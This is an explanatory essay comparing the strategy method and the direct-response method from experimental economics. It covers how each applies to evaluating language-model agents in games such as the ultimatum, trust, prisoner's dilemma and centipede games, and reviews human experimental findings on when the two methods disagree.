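# Asking AI agents for complete conditional policies or observing their choices

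## What a complete policy is and two ways to observe one

The strategy method and the direct-response method are two procedures from experimental economics for studying how an agent behaves when its choice depends on what has happened so far. Under the strategy method, the experimenter asks the agent to say in advance what it would do in every situation that might arise. Under the direct-response method, the experimenter lets a situation arise and records what the agent does. Economists developed both methods with human subjects, but evaluators of AI agents face the same choice between them, since an AI agent's behaviour also depends on circumstances and any one test brings about only a few of them.

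The ultimatum game is a simple example of the difficulty. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder accepts, both get their shares. If the responder rejects, both get nothing. Suppose the proposer offers $2 and the responder rejects it. *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games* (Hu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the experimenter now knows the responder's answer to $2 but has no information about the answer to any other offer. The proposer's choice of offer also determines which of the responder's answers the experimenter observes.

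A contingency, which game theorists call an information set, is a situation in which the agent may have to choose, described by what the agent knows at that point. For the ultimatum responder, each possible offer is a contingency. A complete policy is a rule that specifies a choice, or the probability of each choice, for every contingency. Game theorists call such a rule a strategy, which is where the strategy method gets its name. A complete policy covers even the contingencies that the agent's own earlier choices would rule out; a policy that omits those is a reduced strategy.

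A 1993 experiment by Michael Mitzkewitz and Rosemarie Nagel, reprinted in Mitzkewitz's *Theories of Bounded and Unbounded Rationality in Games of Conflict and Coordination* (2018), shows what a complete policy looks like on paper. A die set the sum at one to six units of a fictitious currency. In one version of the game, the proposer knew the sum, but the responder's answer could depend only on the offer, which could be anything from 0 to 6 in steps of one half. Each responder marked "accept" or "reject" on a decision sheet for all thirteen possible offers before the experimenters threw the die. The experimenters then looked up what the proposer had written for that sum, looked up the responder's answer to that offer, and paid accordingly. The responder could not reconsider once the offer was known. A stated policy that someone carries out for the agent in this way is a binding policy.

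With two possible answers to each of thirteen offers, there are 2^13 = 8,192 complete policies. Watching a responder accept an offer of 2 rules out half of them, leaving 4,096. In practice, an observer would also assume that anyone who accepts 2 accepts everything above 2. Under that assumption, only fourteen policies are possible (one for each lowest acceptable offer, plus "reject everything"), and the same observation leaves five. The assumption fitted all but ten of the 320 sheets that responders filled in. In a second version of the game, where the proposer named a share for himself and the responder did not know what would be left, a single cutoff described only 82.5% of the sheets. Asking only for the lowest acceptable offer, as Wang, Yao and colleagues (2025) did with language models in *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models*, therefore gives a short and usually adequate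 summary of the policy, but it assumes that the policy has a cutoff.

### The games

Four other games come up repeatedly in work on the two methods.

In the trust game, a first mover can pass money to a responder, the experimenter multiplies it, and the responder decides how much to send back. *The strategy versus the direct-response method* (Brandts and Charness, 2011) describes a simplified version by Casari and Cason in which each player starts with 10 units and the first mover passes all or nothing. If the first mover passes the 10 units, the responder receives 50.

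In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each cooperate or defect. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The players usually choose simultaneously, but *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025) describes a sequential version in which the two methods differ clearly. The responder either sees the first mover's choice and responds to it, or makes two choices, one in case the first mover cooperates and one in case the first mover defects.

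In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the same two players play multiple rounds, so each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. In *End Behavior in Sequences of Finite Prisoner's Dilemma Supergames*, Selten and Stoecker (1986) had 35 people play 25 ten-round games, each against a new anonymous opponent. Experienced players typically cooperated until shortly before the end of a game.

In the centipede game, two players take turns, and at each turn the player can take, which ends the game and gives them the larger of two payoffs, or pass, which makes the larger payoff grow. In one six-stage version that Hu and colleagues used, the taker gets 1 and the other player 0 at the first stage, 1.8 and 0.8 at the second, and 2.6 and 1.6 at the third. Passing is therefore worthwhile if the other player passes too, but if the other player takes at the next turn, it leaves the passer with 0.2 less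 than taking would have. Standard theory predicts that the first player takes immediately.

These games differ enormously in how much of a policy one play can show:

| Game | Whose policy | Contingencies in it | Contingencies one play shows |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ultimatum, thirteen possible offers | Responder | 13 | 1 |
| Simplified trust game | Responder | 2 | 1 |
| Sequential prisoner's dilemma | Responder | 2 | 1 |
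| Six-stage centipede | Player who moves first | 3 | 1 to 3 |
| Six-stage centipede | Player who moves second | 3 | 0 to 3 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | Either | 349,525 | 10 |

The last row follows from counting histories. Each round has four possible outcomes, so there are 4^t possible histories after t rounds, and summing 4^t from t = 0 to t = 9 gives 349,525. Because nobody writes out a policy that long, researchers who want a complete policy for a repeated game either ask for a program or limit themselves to simple rules, most often memory-1 strategies, which depend only on the previous round. A memory-1 strategy needs five entries, one for the opening move and one for each possible outcome of the previous round.

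### Where the strategy method came from

Asking people for a complete policy began as a way to study how they reason, and only later became a way to gather data more efficiently. The economist Reinhard Selten proposed it in 1967 to replace the protocol method. As Brandts and Charness tell it, people in a protocol experiment wrote down a reason for each decision as they played, and the experimenters sorted these reasons into classes to get a rough picture of how people had decided. In Selten's procedure, people first played the game by direct response until they understood it. Each person then wrote a complete strategy, which they could discuss with the experimenters and revise as the experiment went on.

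A later study by Selten, Mitzkewitz and Gerald Uhlich shows how much work this could be. In the summer of 1987, 24 economics students in Bonn took a seminar that lasted the whole semester. They played a market game in which two firms choose how much to produce in each of twenty periods and the price falls as total output rises. Nearly all of them played it three times, a week apart. After that they wrote programs in Pascal to play it for them, entered the programs in three computer tournaments, and revised them in between. The reason for going to this trouble was that in ordinary play "only plays are observed and strategies remain hidden": a great many pairs of strategies could have produced any given sequence of outputs. The programs showed things that a record of play could hardly have settled. Typically they made no attempt to predict the opponent and maximised nothing. They aimed at a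 division of output that their author thought fair, and moved towards it or away from it as the opponent did. (The students had played against each other and discussed strategy in class, so these were not 24 independent results, as the three economists acknowledged.)

Most economists now use "strategy method" to mean a much simpler procedure. People read the rules, fill in a choice for each contingency, and collect their money. Brandts and Charness trace this use of the term to a paper by Mitzkewitz and Nagel, who dropped the practice phase because they considered their ultimatum games simple enough without it. Skipping practice seems reasonable for a game with two or thirteen contingencies, but there is some reason to think it matters in complicated games. Selten and his co-authors point to a tournament by Fader and Hauser in which entrants wrote pricing programs without having played the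 game and submitted them only once. No typical structure emerged from those programs, and Selten and his co-authors suggest that this was perhaps because the entrants lacked experience.

### How much data direct response loses

The lighter version spread largely because it yields more data. Brandts and Charness illustrate this with a game from Charness and Rabin's *Understanding Social Preferences with Simple Tests* (2002). The first mover can end the game at once, giving both players 550 units, or let the responder choose between two outcomes: 750 for the first mover and 375 for the responder, or 400 for each. A responder who picks the generous outcome gets 25 fewer units, and the first mover gets 350 more.

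Sixty-six pairs played, 44 in Barcelona and 22 in Berkeley. Only five first movers passed the decision on to the responder, so direct response would have produced five responder choices. The experimenters collected 66 by using the strategy method. They told each responder that the choice would affect the outcome only if the first mover passed the decision on, and asked them to decide as though that had happened.

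The reach probability of a contingency is how likely it is to occur in actual play, and here it was 5/66, or about 8%. At that rate, getting 66 responder choices by direct response would take roughly 870 pairs. Charness and Rabin's reported percentages imply that seven of the 66 responders were generous. If only five of the 66, drawn at random, had made a choice, the chance that none of the seven was among them is about 56%. An experimenter using direct response would more likely than not have seen no generous choices, and could easily have concluded that none of the responders were generous.

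All this assumes that people would have given the same 66 answers if they had actually faced the decision. Charness and Rabin did not believe the method mattered much to their results, but in other experiments the two methods have sometimes produced different results.

Researchers could also get data on a rare contingency by falsely telling the responder that the first mover has passed. Experimental economists rule this out because they do not deceive their subjects.

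### When the agent is a language model

A language model takes a text, called its context, and computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Software draws one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how much chance enters. If the model gives token i the score z_i, then at temperature T the token's probability is

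p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

so that a low T concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, and T = 0 means, by convention, always taking that token.

The same question can therefore get different answers, so a model's complete policy has to consist of probabilities, such as "accept an offer of 2 with probability 0.8". Each answer is a single draw, so estimating a probability p takes repetition. With n independent repetitions, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n), or 4 percentage points for p = 0.8 and n = 100. Two single draws from the same policy disagree with probability 2p(1−p), which is 32% for p = 0.8. The disagreement between two runs of one method on one agent is the noise floor. An evaluator needs to know it before calling a difference between what a model said it would do and what it did a gap.

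Setting the temperature to zero removes less of this variation than one would expect. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, points out that commercial model services still give varying outputs at temperature zero. *LLM-42*, by Gond, Kamath and colleagues, explains that this happens because computers round when they add, so the order of addition affects the result, and that order changes with the number of requests the server is processing together. In Thinking Machines' own test, as reported in tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026), a thousand identical requests to Qwen3-235B produced 80 different texts, which began to diverge around the 103rd token. With software written to fix the order of addition, all thousand were identical. This noise probably wouldn't change a one-word "accept", but a model that reasons at length before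 choosing has much more room to diverge. The evaluator may also be unable to control the temperature. Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the setting, according to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models.

The other difference from people is that an evaluator controls all the context a model sees. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* explains that the service keeps nothing between requests by default, so the caller usually sends the full conversation each time. If the caller leaves out the earlier conversation, the model answers as if it had never met the question before. Nobody can do that with a human responder, who remembers the last offer. This control also removes most of the data advantage that made the strategy method attractive. An evaluator can present each of the thirteen ultimatum offers as a real offer a hundred times, in 1,300 short, separate conversations,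 and fill in the whole table by direct response. The same plan would take 35 million conversations for the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, so filling in the table by direct response is still impractical there.

The evaluator can also write the game's history. Anthropic notes that earlier messages under the model's name need not have come from the model. To see what a model does after six rounds of mutual cooperation and one betrayal, an evaluator can type out those seven rounds and ask for the eighth move. Experimental economists forbid something close to this with people, and the invented history may contain moves that this model would never have made. The method also has technical limits. According to Anthropic's *Release notes*, Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error if the caller edits an earlier message and then sends back a block of the model's reasoning from a later turn. Alternatively, the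 evaluator can use a scripted opponent, a program that steers a real game towards the situation of interest while the model makes all its own moves.

Both methods reach a model as text, so they differ less for a model than for a person in a laboratory. "The proposer offers you 2" and "suppose the proposer offers you 2" differ by one word. The rest of the context may matter as much as the wording. Wang and colleagues gave four models 25 budget decisions, either all in one prompt or one at a time with the earlier exchanges included, and measured how closely each set of choices fit the pursuit of a single consistent goal. The single prompt made the two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, less consistent but had no such effect on GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3. A sheet listing thirteen offers also puts them all in one prompt. An evaluator can avoid this by asking each hypothetical question in a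 fresh conversation, which still counts as the strategy method but prevents one answer from influencing another.

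## When asking and observing should give the same answer, and when they should not

Standard game theory gives a reason to think that none of these procedural details matter. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per player, in which no player could do better by switching policy while the others keep theirs. The strategy method turns a game of successive moves into a simultaneous choice of complete policies. Both games have the same available policies, and any combination of them produces the same payoffs in both. Since Nash equilibria depend only on policies and payoffs, the two games have the same equilibria. Using reduced strategies doesn't change this. If two policies differ only in contingencies that the agent's own earlier moves rule out, they earn the same payoff whatever anyone else does, so merging them just removes a duplicate. Hu and colleagues describe this as the traditional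 justification for the strategy method.

*Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method I*, by Chen and Schonger, illustrates the argument with a small ultimatum game. The proposer divides $4 and can offer only a fair split ($2 each) or an unfair one ($3 for the proposer, $1 for the responder). The responder therefore has four complete policies. Each cell gives the proposer's payoff first.

| | Accept both | Accept fair only | Accept unfair only | Reject both |
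| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fair offer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Unfair offer | 3, 1 | 0, 0 | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Leaving random policies aside, the table has three equilibria. In two of them, the proposer makes the unfair offer, and the responder's policy is to accept either both offers or only the unfair one. In the third, the proposer makes the fair offer, and the responder's policy is to accept only that offer. The game has the same three equilibria when played in sequence. This doesn't establish which equilibrium people will reach, or whether they will reach one at all.

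An evaluator usually wants to know about one agent, and the argument has a version for that case too. Let p(x) be the reach probability of contingency x, s(x) the choice that policy s names there, and u(x, a) the value to the agent of choosing a at x. For an agent that moves once, like the ultimatum responder, the expected value of a policy is

V(s) = Σ_x p(x) · u(x, s(x))

Each term involves a single contingency, so the best policy assigns to every x the choice with the highest u(x, a). An agent that had reached x would make the same choice. The probability of reaching x multiplies u(x, a) equally for every option, so it doesn't affect which is best unless it is zero.

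This derivation rests on four assumptions, any of which can fail in practice. The value u must depend on what happens at x and not on the rest of the sheet, and the reach probability must not depend on the policy. The agent must always pick the best option, however the experimenter lays the options out, and when it arrives at x it must know everything its policy depends on there.

### When writing the policy has a value of its own

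The table above is in dollars, and dollars are all the experimenter controls. Chen and Schonger point out that the players are really playing a game in utilities, which nobody observes. They show that the two methods are equivalent for the players if and only if, for each player, there are constants α and β (with β above zero) such that for every combination of policies z

u_SM(z) = α + β · u_DE(ζ(z))

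Here ζ(z) is the end point that z leads to when people play in sequence, u_DE is the player's utility for that end point, and u_SM is the player's utility for having submitted those sheets. The player must value a set of sheets the same as its outcome, up to the choice of a zero and a unit of utility.

Any preference that depends only on how much money everyone ends up with satisfies this condition, as long as the preference is the same under both methods. That includes altruism, dislike of inequality and any attitude to risk, so concern for fairness isn't by itself a reason to expect the methods to give different answers. Some preferences about things other than money don't make the methods differ either. Chen and Schonger describe a responder who wants to share with someone who professes support for her cause and give nothing to someone who condemns it. Both methods yield the same equilibrium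 even though she cares about what the other player said as well as the money, because her feelings depend on what actually happened.

Trouble starts when the feelings attach to the sheet. Suppose the responder in the $4 game feels dishonoured by accepting the unfair offer, and that this costs her h, somewhere between 0 and 1. If the unfair offer arrives, she accepts it, since 1 − h is still more than nothing. Now suppose she feels the same dishonour when she merely commits herself on paper to accepting it, whether or not the offer ever comes. If she thinks the unfair offer has probability q, her two sensible policies are worth

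accept both: 2(1 − q) + q − h = 2 − q − h

accept fair only: 2(1 − q) = 2 − 2q

The second is larger whenever q is less than h. With h = 0.3 and q = 0.2, accepting both is worth 1.5 and accepting only the fair offer is worth 1.6. So she marks "reject" on the sheet but would accept the same offer if somebody made it to her. Neither answer is a mistake or a lie. If she instead enjoyed having committed herself to accept, she would give the same answer under both methods in this game, but Chen and Schonger note that in general the difference could go either way.

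*Invariance of equilibrium to the strategy method II* (2023) reports a test for differences between the two methods. In the experiment, 156 people, half of them responders, played an online ultimatum game over 50 cents. Proposers did not know which method their responder would face, so the method could not influence their offers. Responders who saw an actual offer accepted 92% of the time. Those who stated in advance which offers they would accept did so 20 percentage points less often, with a standard error of about 8 points. The difference was 22 points after adjusting for the size of the offer.

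In a laboratory version in Magdeburg, 418 people played for €1, and this time the proposers knew the method. With the offer held constant, direct responders were 18 percentage points more likely to accept than those who filled in sheets. In half of the groups, Chen and Schonger tried to make people think more about the choices not reached by calling the players "dictator" and "subject" instead of "proposer" and "respondent". The difference there was 27 points, but the extra nine points are only about 1.8 standard errors. The 18-point figure should also be read with care, because the regression behind it compares a few direct answers, mostly to generous offers, with every line of every sheet, including the low offers that proposers seldom made. A fairer comparison, which counts one answer per pair, still shows a difference. Among offers of 40%, every direct responder accepted, and significantly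 fewer of those who filled in sheets did.

The longer version of *Invariance of Equilibrium to the Strategy Method II* adds three comparisons. In an online trust game with 94 people, where the experimenters tripled the money sent, responders returned $1.85 for each dollar sent under direct response and $0.66 under the strategy method. In a three-player prisoner's dilemma with 585 participants, where people could afterwards pay to take points away from each other, participants took more points from defectors under the strategy method than under direct response. Across the earlier ultimatum experiments that Chen and Schonger collected, the acceptance rate was about 20 percentage points lower under the strategy method. However, only six strategy-method experiments had reported an acceptance rate, and weighting the experiments by size cut the difference to 10 percentage points.

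The experiments provide fairly good evidence that the methods can give very different results in simple games about fairness. It is much less clear whether they differ because people care about what they write. None of the experiments measured this, and stronger emotions at the moment of decision, or carelessness in filling out a long sheet, could produce a similar gap.

### Threats and promises

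An agent can benefit from committing to a binding policy in advance. In the $4 game, a responder who wants only money accepts the unfair offer because she prefers $1 to nothing. A threat to reject it would not be credible, since carrying it out would cost her money. But if she can show the proposer her policy before the offer is made, and the experimenter will enforce it, her best policy is to accept only the fair offer. A proposer who sees that policy offers her $2 instead of $1. The reach probability of the unfair offer now depends on her policy, so she can no longer choose the best answer to each offer separately.

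In most experiments the proposer never sees the sheet, so the threat can't influence the offer. A responder who cares only about money then gains nothing by threatening. If she is certain that the offer will be fair, she also loses nothing, because p(x) = 0 for the unfair offer and her answer to it doesn't affect her expected payoff. The table therefore lists the fair offer, together with "accept fair only", as an equilibrium.

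Game theorists usually rule that equilibrium out by requiring subgame perfection, meaning that the policies must also form an equilibrium from every later point in the game, including points that play never reaches. Chen and Schonger quote a footnote by the economist Alvin Roth explaining that this requirement doesn't carry over to the strategy method, because when players state their strategies simultaneously, the game has no later points to apply it to. Deleting weakly dominated policies can rule the equilibrium out instead. "Accept fair only" is weakly dominated because "accept both" never earns the responder less and sometimes earns more. A theorem that Chen and Schonger take from Hervé Moulin and Jean-Charles Rochet shows that repeatedly deleting such policies leads back to the subgame-perfect payoffs. (The theorem covers games in which players see all earlier moves and no player is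 indifferent between two end points unless everyone is.) So the two methods agree for people who never choose a weakly dominated policy, but people filling in a sheet may not be that careful about offers they don't expect.

Theorists disagree about whether the order of moves should matter. Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens argued in 1986 that the table of reduced strategies contains everything a rational player needs. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten argued in 1988 that the solution of a sequential game must depend on the order of moves. Selten had proposed the strategy method two decades earlier, so at least one of its inventors did not defend it by claiming that a sequential game and its strategy table are interchangeable.

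In 1994, Schotter, Weigelt and Wilson compared the two forms by giving people games drawn either as a matrix of strategies or as a tree of successive moves. According to Chen and Schonger's summary, the presentation made a difference in the simplest games, where people were more likely to use non-credible threats and to fear them. By the reasoning above, we would expect such threats in the matrix, since a player who picks a row or column never has to look at what they would lose by carrying out the threat. The comparison is only a rough guide to the strategy method, because economists who use that method seldom show their subjects a matrix.

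People might make non-credible threats out of confusion, but confusion plays no part in a case Derek Parfit described in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man is stranded in the desert, and a passing driver will take him to town for a reward that he can only pay once they arrive. The man cannot deceive anyone about what he intends. Say the rescue is worth 1,000 to him and the reward is 100. If he is going to pay, the driver takes him and he ends up with 900. If he is not going to pay, the driver sees this and leaves him in the desert, so he ends up with 0. Yet once he is in town, he has 1,000 if he keeps the money and 900 if he pays.

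If we ask this man for a binding policy, he should say that he will pay. If we instead observe him once he is in the town, he will keep the money, provided he considers only what his choice can still bring about. If the driver reads him correctly with probability r, the policy of paying is worth 900r and the policy of refusing is worth 1,000(1 − r). Paying is therefore better whenever r is above about 53%, so the driver does not have to be very perceptive.

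Decision theorists have not settled what a rational agent does on reaching the town. Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects from here on, so he refuses to pay, though in the desert he would gladly have bound himself to do so. Under functional decision theory, a more recent proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, he should choose as though he were settling the output of his decision procedure wherever it appears, including in the driver's prediction, so he pays. Asking and observing would give different answers for the causal agent and the same answer for the functional one, and neither agent errs by the standards of its own theory. An evaluator who finds a gap in a case like this learns something about how the agent treats past commitments. The evaluator also has to be clear about which question is being asked, because "what should be done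 on your behalf in town?" and "what do you expect you would do in town?" have different correct answers for the causal agent.

### How the list of options changes the answer

Now suppose some players choose at random instead of deliberately. In a six-stage centipede game, each player has three opportunities to take. Under direct response, a random player tosses a coin at each one. Under the full strategy method, the player marks "take" or "pass" for all three, and four of the eight possible sheets have "take" marked at the first opportunity. Under the reduced strategy method, the player picks one of four options: take at the first, second or third opportunity, or never.

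| Method | Takes at first | Takes at second | Takes at third | Never takes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Direct response | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Full strategy method | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Reduced strategy method | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

Merging duplicate policies was harmless for equilibrium, but it makes random players take later. Lin and Palfrey (2024), in *Cognitive hierarchies for games in extensive form*, worked out how this affects the other players. In their Dynamic Cognitive Hierarchy model, players differ in how many steps ahead they reason. Level-0 players choose at random. Each higher-level player believes that all the others are at lower levels, correctly estimates the relative numbers at those levels, revises that estimate as the game unfolds, and picks the best response.

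The centipede game described earlier, where both payoffs rise by 0.8 with each pass, illustrates the spread. A level-1 second mover thinks the opponent is random, so she passes in the hope of more and takes only at stage six, the last. A level-2 first mover who reaches stage five can take 4.2. Passing gives him 4.0 if the second mover takes at stage six and 5.8 if she passes. Taking is therefore better if the chance that she passes is below 1/9, or about 11%.

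He believes she is either level 0, and so plays randomly, or level 1, and so passes twice and then takes. Suppose level-1 players are 1.25 times as common as level-0 players, the ratio Hu and colleagues estimated from a pilot experiment. The prior probabilities are then 4/9 for level 0 and 5/9 for level 1. By this point she has passed twice. Under direct response, a random player passes twice with probability 1/4, so the probability that she is random falls to 1/6. A random player passes again half the time, so the chance of another pass is 1/12, or 8%, and he takes. Under the reduced strategy method, a random player passes at her first two opportunities with probability 1/2. The probability that she is random is then 2/7 and the chance of another pass is 1/7, or 14%, so he chooses "never take".

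So this first mover, who doesn't choose at random himself, answers the two methods differently because he expects random players to behave differently under them. In a population with enough high-level players, his taking at stage five would give some second movers a reason to take at stage four, and so on towards the start. Lin and Palfrey prove that in games of this kind, whatever the mix of levels, the lowest level of player who takes at a given stage is never higher under direct response than under the reduced strategy method. The proof requires that the payoff increase at each pass be neither so small that every reasoning player takes at once nor so large that everyone passes. The full strategy method should give the same results as direct response, because random players behave identically under both.

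García-Pola, Iriberri and Kovářík (2020), in *Hot versus cold behavior in centipede games*, had already compared direct response with a stopping-point menu in four centipede games. The methods gave statistically different results in two games, and people stopped earlier under direct response in both. Lin and Palfrey reanalysed the data, using the 151 people who had chosen stopping points and the first game played by each of the 352 direct responders. They found earlier stopping under direct response in the three games where their model required it, though only marginally in one. In the fourth game, where the model made no firm prediction, they found no significant difference. The results fit the model well, but the data were collected before the test was devised. Lin (2024) also found the predicted pattern in a new experiment with the dirty-faces game, where players see each other's faces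 but must infer the state of their own from what the others do.

Hu and colleagues designed a stricter test. In a pilot with 16 people, they estimated an average level of 1.25, which they used to select six centipede games. The model predicted a large difference between methods in three of the games and a small one in the other three. Then 192 people played all six games under all three methods. For the two strategy methods, the experimenters matched the same pairs of people as in direct response and worked out where each game would have ended.

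On average, games ended at stage 3.859 under direct response, 4.002 under the reduced strategy method and 3.861 under the full strategy method, where 7 means that nobody took. Games ended significantly later under the reduced method than under direct response (p = 0.044) or the full method (p = 0.025), and the latter two did not differ. This is the predicted pattern, but the effect is only about a seventh of a stage. The individual games fit the prediction less well. In the table below, the predicted difference is the largest gap between direct response and the reduced method in the share of games that should have ended by any given stage.

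| Game | Predicted difference | Direct | Reduced | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payoffs rise by 0.5 per pass | 0.128 | 4.604 | 4.906 | 4.312 |
| Payoffs rise by 0.8 per pass | 0.251 | 5.396 | 5.375 | 5.490 |
| Payoffs double, larger is 2.5 times smaller | 0.188 | 5.365 | 5.385 | 5.344 |
| Payoffs double, larger is 4 times smaller | 0.251 | 4.646 | 4.698 | 4.510 |
| Fixed total, smaller share falls to 40% per pass | 0.072 | 1.229 | 1.406 | 1.510 |
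| Fixed total, smaller share falls to 80% per pass | 0.460 | 1.917 | 2.240 | 2.000 |

The model's predictions about the sizes of the effects were wrong. Games chosen because the model predicted a large effect ended 0.118 of a stage later on average under the reduced method than under direct response, while those chosen for a small predicted effect ended 0.167 of a stage later. The game worked through above, where payoffs rise by 0.8, was supposed to show a large effect but showed essentially none. The fifth game also ended significantly later under the full method than under direct response, which should not happen according to the model.

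Hu and colleagues revised their model to let the reasoning players make errors, choosing better options more often than worse ones but not always (economists call this quantal response). Errors give the methods another reason to differ, because a bad answer for a stage that play reaches one time in twenty lowers a planner's expected payoff by only a twentieth as much as it lowers that of a player who is actually there. They fitted the extended model to the old pilot data, and it predicted large effects in a different pair of games, the first and last in the table. The results fit this grouping much better. Between the reduced method and direct response, the difference averaged 0.312 of a stage in the two games and 0.057 in the other four (p = 0.057 for the contrast). Between the reduced and full methods, it averaged 0.417 and 0.003 (p = 0.003). The pilot data came from different people, which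 counts in favour of the extended model, but Hu and colleagues turned to it only after the original had failed, so it still needs a test on new games.

The design has one weakness that was hard to avoid. Playing a centipede game in sequence reveals how it ended, so direct response always came last, after people had already been through the same six games twice. The comparison between the reduced and full methods doesn't have this problem, because half of the sessions ran those two in the opposite order. So it is the cleaner evidence that the layout of the options matters.

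The experiment also gives a measure of how much data direct response loses in a game with few contingencies. Each method covered 1,152 cases of one person playing one game. Direct response revealed the person's full reduced strategy in 730 of them, or 63%. It produced 2,160 separate choices to take or pass, against 2,763 under the reduced method and 3,456 under the full method, which is 21.8% and 37.5% fewer. (Hu and colleagues give the shortfalls as 28% and 60%, but those figures are how many *more* choices the strategy methods produced.)

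Evaluators of language models also have to choose a layout. A prompt that offers four stopping points elicits the same reduced strategies as one that asks three take-or-pass questions. But if the model chooses partly at random, its random choices will tend to stop later with the four-option menu than with the three questions.

### When the agent forgets

The strategy method and direct response also record different kinds of randomness. Someone who randomises when filling in a sheet draws one whole policy at the start (a mixed strategy), while someone who plays move by move can randomise afresh each time (a behavioural strategy). Harold Kuhn proved in 1953 that the two are equivalent in games with perfect recall, where players never forget anything they knew or did. For every mixed strategy, there is a behavioural strategy that gives every outcome the same probability, whatever the other players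 do, and the reverse is also true.

To convert probabilities over policies into the probability of an action at some contingency, an evaluator adds up the probabilities of all the policies under which the agent's own moves would allow it to get there, then calculates what share of that total belongs to policies that choose the action. For example, if the random player picks one of its four stopping points with equal probability, it takes with probability 1/4 at the first opportunity, 1/3 at the second and 1/2 at the third. Under perfect recall, an evaluator can therefore compare a set of sheets with a record of play, even though the agent randomised at a different moment in each.

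Without perfect recall, the theorem fails. Suppose an agent chooses left or right twice, and wins if its choices match and an opponent, who must guess a side in advance, guesses the other one. If the agent tosses a coin once and uses the result for both choices, the opponent guesses wrong half the time, so the agent wins with probability 1/2. Now suppose the agent has forgotten its first choice by the time it makes the second. If it chooses left with probability a the first time and b the second, it wins with probability ab against a guess of right and (1 − a)(1 − b) against a guess of left. No values of a and b make both larger than 1/4. The agent can describe the coin-toss policy and could give it to someone else to carry out, but it can't follow the policy itself.

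Language models can easily end up in this position, because a model's only record of its earlier reasoning is its context. If a model chooses "left both times" in private reasoning, and the software does not send that reasoning back with the next turn, the model no longer has the result of its coin toss. It can toss again, but the second result will match the first only by chance.

Forgetting also affects policies with no randomness. Suppose a model's stated policy for a ten-round prisoner's dilemma is to overlook the opponent's first defection and defect for good after the second. During play, the software keeps only the last three rounds in the context to save space. The opponent defects in rounds one and six. At round seven the context contains only rounds four to six, which include one defection, so the model cooperates, although its policy calls for defection. The stated policy can distinguish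 all 4^9 = 262,144 possible histories before the tenth round, but the model in play can distinguish only the 4^3 = 64 possible records of the last three rounds. If the policy requires different moves after two histories that end in the same three rounds, the model must get at least one of them wrong.

Some policies still work when the software removes earlier rounds from the context. A player who defects for good after the *first* defection needs to remember only the previous round, because the player's own defections afterward show that the punishment has begun. Whether a shortened context creates a stated-acted gap therefore depends on both the policy and how much the software removes. If the stated policy were binding, a program with the complete record could carry it out without error, as it could a policy written as code, and the gap would disappear without any change in the model.

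## What experiments with people found

Experimental economists have often checked whether the two methods agree, usually by having some people state conditional choices (the strategy method) while others play the same game and respond directly. In their 2011 survey, Brandts and Charness collected 29 comparisons, of which sixteen found no difference, four found a difference, and nine had mixed results. The strategy method therefore doesn't always change behaviour, but working out when it does has proved much harder.

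### What the count leaves out

Brandts and Charness gave each comparison a single verdict. "Mixed" covers anything from a difference in one of several measures to similar averages with different individual behavior. In a market-entry experiment by Seale and Rapoport, for example, players chose whether to enter a market with limited room. The method barely affected the average number of entrants (one of 30 statistical tests showed a difference), but it did affect whether individuals followed a clear cutoff. The choice of method therefore matters a lot for describing any particular player but hardly at all for predicting how crowded the market will be.

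Sixteen studies found no difference between the methods and four found one. Brandts and Charness calculated how often such a lopsided split would occur if a study were equally likely to land on either side (p = 0.007). This doesn't seem like the right comparison. Even if the methods never differed, a study using the usual 5% threshold would report a difference one time in twenty, so we would expect one or two such studies out of 29. There were four, plus nine with mixed results.

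Small studies also easily find "no difference". In a trust game run by Meidinger, Robin and Ruffieux, one of the nine mixed cases, eight of 19 direct responders (42%) were cooperative, against five of 19 (26%) under the strategy method. That gap is far from statistically significant. With groups of that size, it would have to reach about 30 percentage points to be significant.

Some of the comparisons don't involve two groups playing the same game. In five of the sixteen that found no difference, the same people stated a choice and could then revise it, so the finding is that few of them did. Without those five, the count is eleven to four and the same test gives p = 0.07. Another of the sixteen compares the ultimatum games of Mitzkewitz and Nagel with experiments by Amnon Rapoport and his colleagues, who used 101 possible sums of money instead of six and warned that the comparison was problematic.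 One of the four studies that found a difference has a similar weakness, because Murphy, Rapoport and Parco compared rounds 31 to 60 of one experiment with rounds 61 to 90 of another.

### Punishment

Within the survey, the methods' results differ most consistently on punishment. In an experiment Brandts and Charness published in 2003, one player sent a message about whether he intended to take an action that was good or bad for the other. Both then chose their actions at the same time, and the second player could pay to punish the first for a bad action. Under the strategy method, she decided whether to punish before knowing what he had done, and her decision took effect only if he had chosen the bad action.

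Brosig, Weimann and Yang (2003) used a game in which a first mover could be generous or selfish. If he was selfish, the responder could take 7 German marks and leave him 10, or punish him by taking only 5 and leaving him with a loss of 4.

The table gives the share of responders who punished or rejected in these two experiments and in two ultimatum experiments from the survey, one by Güth, Huck and Müller (2001) and one by Oxoby and McLeish (2004).

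| Experiment | What the responder reacted to | Strategy method | Direct response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brandts and Charness, 2003 | Bad action after a deceptive message | 28% | 56% |
| Brandts and Charness, 2003 | Bad action after an accurate message | 12% | 27% |
| Brosig and colleagues | Selfish choice, punishment costs 2 marks | 0% | 42% |
| Güth and colleagues | Unequal proposal | 30% | 44% |
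| Oxoby and McLeish | Offer of 3 out of 10 | about 50% | almost 90% |
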